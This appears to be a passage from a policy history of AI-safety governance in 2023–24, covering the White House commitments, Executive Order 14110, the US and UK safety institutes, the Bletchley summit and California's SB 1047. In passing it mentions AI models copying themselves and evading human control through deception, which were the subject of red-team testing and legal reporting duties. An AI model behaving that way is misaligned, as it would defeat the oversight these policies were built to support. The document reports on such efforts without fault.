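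The first promise mattered most to the community. Companies would "red-team" their models, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harm it could do, and would bring in independent experts to help. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists what the testers should look for. Any security official or civil rights lawyer would have thought of most of the list: help with weapons or cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and bias.

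But the list also includes a model's capacity to copy itself, which raises worries about loss of control. Before releasing GPT-4 in March, OpenAI had already let the Alignment Research Center, a small group founded by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, test whether the model could do this.

The companies' remaining promises were to share information about dangers, guard their model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), reward outsiders who found flaws, and label AI-generated pictures and sound. They also promised to report on their models' limits, study bias and privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

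None of this burdened the companies much. The promises that mentioned particular models applied only to ones more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, and the text contained no penalties. The companies had also helped to write it. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that officials had worked on the terms with the chief executives after their May meeting at the White House.

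By June 2024 fifteen companies had made the promises. Buchanan pointed to the long test reports published with new versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude, which anyone could use to hold the companies to their promises. These reports are only modest evidence that the promises changed behaviour, because OpenAI had published a similar one on GPT-4 four months before it made the promises. The White House called the promises "only a first step" and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws.

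### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duty is the nearest the community came to binding law that year. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order named three ways in which it might do so:

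- helping non-experts to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

A definition like that is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what it will be able to do, but its developer knows roughly how much computation training will take. So until Commerce wrote a better criterion, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

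Owners also had to report large computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their red-teaming results, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, which Michigan Public (2023) describes as a Korean War-era law that expands presidential authority, especially over national security. Buchanan said the administration was using this wartime authority to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests".

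The order's wording was weaker than that. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, issued guidance on testing, a company only had to hand over the results of whatever relevant tests it had conducted. The reporting duty gave officials no power to block a model that did badly. Buchanan acknowledged that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". Alstott estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was several times more than any existing system had needed, so the duty probably applied to no finished model on the day Biden signed the order.

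The pause letter had called for governments to track large training runs, and seven months later President Biden ordered companies to disclose them. This was still a real change because companies couldn't decline, as they could with a voluntary promise. But the duty depended on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

### The rest of the order

The order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, and the reporting requirement for models and computing clusters fills less than one. Safety and security was the first of its eight guiding principles. The others were innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

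Some of these principles were quite specific. The one on workers called for collective bargaining and warned against undue workplace surveillance. The one on civil rights stated that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. The one on competition targeted large firms that use their control of chips, cloud storage and data to disadvantage rivals, a group that would include several of the companies that had just made promises to the White House.

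Labour and civil rights groups had pressed for this. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials, according to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). In June Biden told civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed. Biden himself put particular weight on labelling AI-generated material, having seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard how three seconds of recorded speech could be turned into a whole invented conversation. He worried about older people losing money to callers who sounded like relatives.

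The community's priorities were more prominent in the executive order's deadlines than in the share of its text they took up. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to finish their tasks, and an official told reporters that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines.

### A testing institute with little money

Vice-President Harris announced the US AISI in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Buchanan said that the institute "came out of the executive order", which required NIST to write guidelines for testing models. The institute became part of NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where Buchanan said she had been a key partner in the order. The AI-safety community had wanted such an institute, and in April 2024 one of the community's leading figures, Paul Christiano, became its head of AI safety.

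The institute had little power. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had the authority to demand information, although its questions were supposed to draw on the institute's standards. The institute needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The companies had promised early access, and Buchanan expected testing to begin in the summer of 2024. Asked in an interview whether companies would have to explain where their training data came from, he replied that the government couldn't compel them to tell the public, and that Congress would have to decide what it could compel.

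Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had committed to start CSET. On that budget, the institute could hire some specialists and write guidance, but it would struggle to match the salaries or computing power of the companies it was meant to examine.

### Congress

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that was the most ambitious proposal in Congress and the closest to what licensing advocates wanted. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in risky settings such as facial recognition. The framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue, and denied AI companies Section 230 protection, the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post.

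This document had support from both parties and covered two of the community's requests, licensing and liability. But it was a one-page outline, and the Senate never voted on a licensing law based on it.

Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, moved more slowly. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 guests. The first, on 13 September, brought Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Bill Gates together with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, though this did not commit them to any particular rule.

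Members of the community took part in these meetings. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy attended the second forum, on innovation, as did the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, also attended. A decade earlier it would have been hard to imagine the Senate majority leader spending an afternoon on that subject. But the guest list also shows that Schumer treated the community as one interest among many.

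In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, published the resulting roadmap for AI policy. Its title began with "Driving U.S. Innovation", and its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. By comparison, Congress had just allowed the US AISI a maximum of $10 million.

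Frazier cites the roadmap's section on safeguarding against AI risks as evidence of the community's political relevance. That seems fair for official framing, but the section left Senate committees to work out what the law should be. All three of Schumer's co-authors had Horizon fellows, so the community had unusually good access here, yet very little legislation resulted.

Senator Mitt Romney, whom Alstott's hearing had frightened, tried again in April 2024, when he and three colleagues published a framework for federal oversight of frontier models that might help someone build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It didn't become law either, and the 2023–2024 Congress passed no statute that put safety duties on frontier developers.

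Nobody in the White House had claimed that an executive order could replace legislation. Four days after Biden signed the order, *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged Congress to take up the same agenda in the coming months. During those months, companies and investors lobbied against licensing, and the senators who supported it never secured enough votes.

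### Who shaped the executive order?

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, made the most detailed case that the community wrote the important part. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, he claimed that RAND had an "outsized role", above all in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no part in crafting the order.

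Cruz added that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which is an exaggeration. The order uses his threshold of 10^26 operations and requires owners of large clusters to report them. But Alstott wanted companies to protect their models, and the order only made them describe the protection they had. He wanted checks on every customer who ran a huge computation, but the order asked for rules only on foreign customers. It also created a scheme for screening synthetic DNA, though mainly by putting conditions on federally funded research. The reporting duty omits his most demanding proposal, independent assessment that could lead to a model being held back.

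The order included the proposed number and reporting system but not the strongest powers. An identical number in two documents six weeks apart is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show whether the idea went from RAND to the White House or the other way. Alstott had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council before he joined RAND, and he testified while officials were preparing the order, so he could have been describing a plan that he knew they favoured. Politico's report of written drafts makes it more likely that the idea came from RAND, but the drafts themselves would settle the matter.

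White House staff's accounts focus on Biden and the people around him. In early April an aide showed the president ChatGPT by having it turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (June 2023) that senior officials were soon meeting two or three times a week, steered by the office of Jeff Zients, the chief of staff. Several people familiar with the work credited Zients with its speed. Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, recalled that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and said that it gave the president "plenty more to worry about".

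Other prominent Democrats were pushing in the same direction. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, called for executive action as early as April in *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Landers and Barr's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023), Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June and met company heads, campaigners and academics. His aides said that he raised bias and discrimination as well as national security. Given this pressure, Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI even without RAND's input.

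National-security officials have a claim to credit for the weapons and cyber provisions. Landers and Barr report that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on national-security recommendations, and both already understood the danger of bioweapons. The companies' claim is strongest for the July promises, which the order built on. It is weaker for the reporting duty, although they had little reason to oppose a rule that mostly covered information careful developers already collected.

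These groups overlapped, which makes it harder to divide the credit. Buchanan, who had come from CSET, was the White House's chief adviser on AI when it wrote the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from documents released under freedom-of-information law, that Matheny had brought him in under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university.

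Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Nothing in the documents contradicts him. Security concerns explain his best-known work there, on restricting sales of advanced chips to China, at least as well as worry about extinction does. But he expected very powerful AI. He later told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. An adviser who expected that had good reason to want advance notice of large training runs, and would have needed little persuading from RAND.

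Most likely, Biden's staff decided to issue an order; civil rights groups, unions and security officials supplied most of its content; and RAND provided much of the design for tracking the largest models. Without the AI-safety community, the order would probably still have dealt with bioweapons and cyberattacks, but it would have been much less likely to set a threshold of 10^26 operations or ask companies whether their models could copy themselves.

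## Why did London host a safety summit and found an institute?

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised to regulate AI lightly and to pass no new law for the time being. By November he was hosting the American vice-president and a Chinese minister at Bletchley Park to discuss catastrophic risk, and Britain had a public institute for testing frontier models. Sunak had changed his mind about which dangers deserved money and attention, but he still didn't want to legislate, and the summit placed no new legal duties on AI companies.

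### The March white paper

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) listed five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge a decision. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and left existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, to apply the principles. Once Parliament had time, ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account, unless the voluntary version was working well enough.

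In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented this approach as a benefit of Brexit. Britain had left the European Union, which was writing a detailed AI law, and could choose rules that would make it an "AI superpower". A box on risk assessment gives existential risk as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central team would monitor. Ministers added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. So in March officials already knew about the community's greatest worry and had decided that monitoring it was enough.

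### An essay, a meeting and £100 million

About two weeks later Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that the race to "God-like AI" must slow down. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that such a system could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could destroy the human race. He wanted companies to spend more on alignment research, cooperate with one another and accept some government oversight.

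Effective altruists saw Hogarth as an ally. In *FT*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them wrote that he had got a lot of things right and quoted his ending, about a sister who died of a brain tumour in 2015. Hogarth was an investor who shared the hope that a superhuman intelligence would cure such diseases, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six days before all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. According to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The chief executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with an initial £100 million. In May Sunak still wanted the taskforce to help improve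 public services as well as develop approaches to safety.

In June he made Hogarth its chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first among the unit's tasks. It also promised the unit the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth was now leading a government body with a nine-figure budget, about two months after telling AI companies to slow down. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the UK AISI.

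Sunak had committed the £100 million before Hogarth arrived. Over the summer, the unit's purpose moved from a mixture of adoption and safety towards testing for dangerous capabilities. This shift is the clearest sign in London of influence by people who feared catastrophe, but the company heads had talked to Sunak about the same dangers and may have been partly responsible for it.

Sunak announced the summit in early June, on his first trip to the White House as prime minister. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic", with the extinction statement fresh in their minds and no settled idea of how to respond to ChatGPT. Sunak therefore had little competition when he offered a date and place to meet.

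### The people around Sunak

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies, and knew the leaders of the top AI companies well. He helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME, and later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Lawfare's *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* repeats Politico's description of him as Britain's most powerful technology adviser.

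Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI in Downing Street. He led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He now directs the institute, which has since been renamed. He came from Conservative politics. He had advised Michael Gove, then education secretary, and had been digital director of Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

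Participants also give much of the credit to Nitarshan Rajkumar, a technical expert in the civil service. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, Clifford said few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress, and Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Both men were in a position to know what he had contributed, though people are generous to departing colleagues.

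Some journalists saw a takeover by effective altruists. Besides Bordelon's article, Politico ran a story that year on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, warned that the taskforce's members might put private interests ahead of the public interest.

A Byline Times investigation (2023) concentrated on Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute. He was part of the taskforce, and his Alignment Research Center was one of its technical partners for the summit. He was also advising Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, where he then worked. The technology department didn't answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

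The journalists were more accurate about the technical staff than about the people closest to Sunak. Christiano clearly belonged to the community. So did Jade Leung, who joined the institute from OpenAI in October 2023 and had earlier helped found Oxford's centre on AI governance. Clifford came from start-ups and de Zoete from Brexit politics. Hogarth was somewhere in between, because he had built his career as an investor but by April 2023 was writing about extinction as his main concern. The community supplied much of the expertise, but outsiders who had come to share some of its fears took the idea to the prime minister.

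### Why Sunak chose safety

Clifford explained the decision a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much to train. More investment generally produced more capable models, but even their makers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do. Sunak therefore saw the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm" and wanted governments to be ready.

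Some of Sunak's behaviour supports this account. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that his officials were pressing other countries in October to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". If he had wanted only good publicity, he would have chosen less contentious language. An official told MPs that Sunak also gave the subject a great deal of his own time, but that official worked for his government.

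A second motive was to find Britain a role after Brexit. The joint statement in May described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. Europe was writing the most detailed law and America had most of the companies, so hosting the discussion was one of the few leading roles left. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London and could plausibly invite both Washington and Beijing. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited Sunak with attempting global leadership, even though the preparations had been turbulent.

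Sunak may also have wanted a legacy before the election, which he had to call by January 2025 with his party far behind in the polls. The photograph with Gill's article shows him giving his big speech on AI in front of a Conservative slogan about "long-term decisions". A summit and an institute could be set up in a few months, whereas a new regulator would have needed a bill and perhaps years of work. No participant has said that Sunak acted for the sake of a legacy, so this motive is inferred from the timing.

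Critics can also point out that in September 2025 Sunak was seeking official clearance for a paid job as a senior adviser to Anthropic, as the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) shows. But a job two years later, after he had lost office, is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2023, because it is just as consistent with a real interest in the subject.

Brexit and the election explain why Sunak wanted to host a summit, but not why he chose safety as its subject, since a summit on AI and growth would have given him the same stage and fitted his white paper better. Clifford said that people often asked him, as an entrepreneur, why the government wasn't emphasising innovation, and he answered that the public would only adopt AI it could trust. I think Sunak chose safety mainly because of what he heard between April and June from Hogarth, Clifford, the company heads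 and the scientists who signed the open letters. Their advice seems to have convinced him, so it is probably impossible to tell whether he was acting on advice or from conviction.

### What Bletchley produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the opportunities of AI and affirms that it should be safe, "human-centric" and responsible. The signatories also accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", the phrase Sunak had wanted.

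On the summit's second day, nine developers agreed to work with governments to test their next models for extreme risks before release. They were the seven companies that had made the first promises to the White House in July, plus the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The governments were those of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and a few partners such as Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

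Clifford gave the committee two reasons why companies couldn't do all the testing themselves. The first was that they didn't know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them. The second was that OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time, but there would be strong commercial pressure to release the next model early.

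Testers would get the same kind of access the public would get. If a company planned to offer a model only as a chatbot, officials would test it as a chatbot and wouldn't ask for the weights. Three leading laboratories had already agreed over the summer to give the taskforce access, on terms that barred the laboratories from training future models on the testers' questions.

Ministers from the 28 countries also commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a shared account of climate research. Each country would nominate experts without large commercial interests, and a small British secretariat would support them. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies. It became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came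 out in January 2025.

Sunak also launched the UK AISI. In his closing speech (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), he said the institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

This was a success by Clifford's own standard. He said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, nobody could have counted on concrete announcements beforehand.

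### What the summit left open

The declaration created no formal obligations. The testing agreement wasn't law either, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". No country agreed to license frontier models or to pause their development.

China took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford said the organisers had never planned to include it, though some newspapers reported its absence as a refusal. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not sell to each other's customers, and that the tests would involve security services that don't cooperate. While Sunak met the companies and friendly governments, a Chinese minister attended a parallel session on the scientific report, which Donelan chaired. So China helped define the danger, but Britain and its partners had no promise that anybody would test Chinese models for it.

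Clifford named three subjects on which agreement had been hardest:

- Open-source models, which a developer publishes in full. Supporters value the transparency and don't want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents point out that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public.
- The meaning of safety, and in particular whether bias and unequal economic effects belong under that heading.
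- The concentration of frontier AI in a few rich companies in America, Britain and China, and what that means for poorer countries.

The summit also set no limit beyond which a model would be too dangerous to release. In a review of its first year, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it was still working with companies, academics and other governments to define specific thresholds.

At home, the government moved slightly further from binding AI law. The week before the summit, Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, as Heale reported in The Spectator. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for a small AI bill in the next legislative programme. The King's Speech, which set out that programme on 7 November, included neither the bill nor the duty on regulators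 that ministers had expected to introduce when they wrote the white paper. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that regulators had shown no evidence of lacking powers. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed new powers for AI.

### Complaints about the guest list

Just before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and researchers wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the event focused too much on remote existential risks. Raji and others had already been making this argument in Washington.

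Mian told MPs that the reporting had been "slightly overdone" and that the supposed division between groups interested in present harms and those interested in existential ones was "massively oversold". The government had invited civil society organisations and published their names. His officials had also held events before the summit with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. Clifford added that one of the taskforce's summit presentations dealt with bias and showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class.

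This answers the claim that the summit ignored present harms altogether. It's less convincing about who was included, because Mian named two learned societies, a national research institute and a trade association for technology companies, none of which represents workers who might lose their jobs to algorithms. Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

Clark's better example of neglect was the government's scheme for public bodies to publish how they use algorithms, which had produced only six reports in more than a year. But ministers had also left the scheme out of the white paper they published in March, before they turned towards frontier risk. Sunak's interest in catastrophic risk can't have caused a failure that was already there, though it may have made the failure easier to overlook.

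### Building an institute quickly

The institute started quickly because it was the taskforce under a new name. It already had a chair and a budget, and had been working for several months. Its advisers included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, which gave it credibility with scientists and security officials. The prime minister also personally supported it, so other departments had less reason to obstruct it.

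The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce had limits. Heale cites James Phillips's argument that the AI taskforce had a much trickier job. A vaccine trial has an agreed measure of success, but in 2023 researchers were still inventing tests for dangerous AI. Mian admitted that much of the work shown at Bletchley had not been peer reviewed.

Recruitment went better than officials had feared. Mian said that specialists from universities and companies wanted to come, partly because they agreed that the industry shouldn't be "marking its own homework". The institute could pay technical staff an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary, which narrowed the gap with AI companies' offers. Leung still took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI to become its chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. She wanted decisions about AI to rest with a body that represents the public.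 Money alone would not have attracted people like her, so years of community-building in Oxford probably helped the British government directly with recruitment.

By May 2024 the institute had more than thirty technical staff. The American institute was just as old but had appointed its first director only that February.

The financial gap was even wider. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), as excerpted by the magazine seller DiscountMags, gives the British body's funding as £100 million ($127 million), about ten times the American budget. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Mian said the £100 million covered two financial years. Britain was spending roughly six times as much a year as the $10 million that Congress allowed. Mian also promised funding at the same level until the end of the decade, although a later government could cut it.

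Sunak's majority in Parliament let him promise this money, while Biden had to wait for Congress. Sunak could also have used his majority to give the institute legal powers, but he chose not to, so its researchers depended on the companies' consent, as the Americans did.

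## How did opponents of safety regulation organise in 2023 and 2024?

The American turn against AI-safety rules began under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 sped it up. From the autumn of 2023, investors, technology companies and start-up founders built a lobby that had hardly existed when Sam Altman urged the Senate to require licences for advanced AI. By the time of the election, a licensing law had no realistic chance of passing Congress, and a Democratic governor had vetoed the most ambitious state bill on frontier AI.

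### Accelerationists and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started in 2022 among mostly anonymous Twitter accounts. The name is a parody of effective altruism. Its followers thought that technology and markets improve life when left alone, so they saw attempts to slow AI as the real danger. The movement would probably have had little influence in Washington without rich allies.

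Marc Andreessen, the most important of these opponents, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. Two weeks before Biden signed his executive order, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so stopping it was a form of murder. Effective altruists also count the lives that a decision might save or lose, but they usually favour slower AI development.

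Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered harmful, along with sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety. The first "patron saint" he named was Beff Jezos, the best-known e/acc account. He insisted that techno-optimism wasn't a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and events soon supported the claim that it was political. In December 2023 Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would back politicians who supported technology and oppose those who didn't. Both men endorsed Trump in July 2024.

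AI rules were only one of their grievances. The New York Times reported that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch sides, according to the page on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in Kris Yotam's wiki. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested heavily in cryptocurrency and resented how Biden's regulators treated it. The AI-safety community therefore gained a powerful opponent partly because of disputes in which it had no part.

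### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The non-profit board controlled the company and owed its first duty to humanity, not to investors. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman had his job back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

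The directors gave no details, so others supplied an explanation. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the board's "religion" of effective altruism. This was plausible at the time because Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and during the crisis she told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Venture capitalists could now tell senators that effective altruists had nearly destroyed America's leading AI company over a weekend.

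Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also accused him of lying to other directors after her paper appeared, to try to push her off the board. Altman disputed her recollection. But Sutskever, who was not an effective altruist, confirmed under oath in 2025 that he had compiled a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

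WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, though the firm thought that his conduct hadn't required his removal. It found no sign that the board had acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. So the evidence doesn't fit the story that effective altruists were trying to stop a dangerous model. Safety did matter indirectly, because directors can't supervise safety precautions that the chief executive misleads them about.

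The crisis could have strengthened the case for regulation. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, so governments had to act. But they published the article six months after Altman's return, when many people in technology and politics had already accepted Khosla's version of events.

### Open models and the new lobbyists

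Some large companies had opposed licensing from the start. When Altman proposed it to the Senate in May 2023, IBM executive Christina Montgomery, testifying beside him, argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI. That July, Meta released its Llama 2 model for almost anyone to download. In December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of about fifty companies, universities and other organisations that promoted open models. Meta also had a commercial reason to promote them, because it earned its money from advertising and could give models away and avoid depending on a rival's.

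In May 2024 Politico's Brendan Bordelon, who had investigated the effective altruist network the previous autumn, reported that a new wave of lobbyists was telling lawmakers that AI was above all a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China. IBM and Meta led the loosely coordinated campaign, which also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch.

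Several lawmakers had changed their tone. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could have very serious negative effects, but said they didn't include "an army of evil robots". Senator Todd Young, who had employed a Horizon fellow, thought the government's existing steps were broadly appropriate.

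The lobbyists used a method similar to the AI-safety community's, but they had far more people. They offered to educate busy offices about an unfamiliar technology, according to the Associated Press' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that the number of lobbyists hired to work on AI issues rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. By early 2026 the industry was also spending on elections, and one fund, Leading the Future, claimed $125 million, according to Sludge (2026).

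Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the campaign had worked, because no law to regulate AI was moving forward. The lack of a law is weak evidence, since Congress seldom passes technology laws. The changed statements of Lieu and Obernolte are better evidence, though both had also seen GPT-4 in use for a year without a catastrophe. Brian Chau, an opponent of regulation, argues in his newsletter, From the New World, that lawmakers had simply caught up with the evidence. He also quotes another critic, who said legislators had first listened to effective altruists because "they were the only ones who showed up". The two explanations are compatible, because lobbyists brought some of the sceptical evidence to Congress.

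Even Biden's administration moved towards the opponents' position on one point. In his executive order, Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor the dangers of these models but not to restrict them for now.

### What SB 1047 required

In California, the two sides fought over a specific bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction.

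The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further, came under the bill only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill was concerned with "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI system carried out with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. A developer had to:

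- protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down before training began;
- publish a safety plan and test whether the model could cause critical harm;
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Staff who raised concerns would have legal protection, and operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computation to train such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

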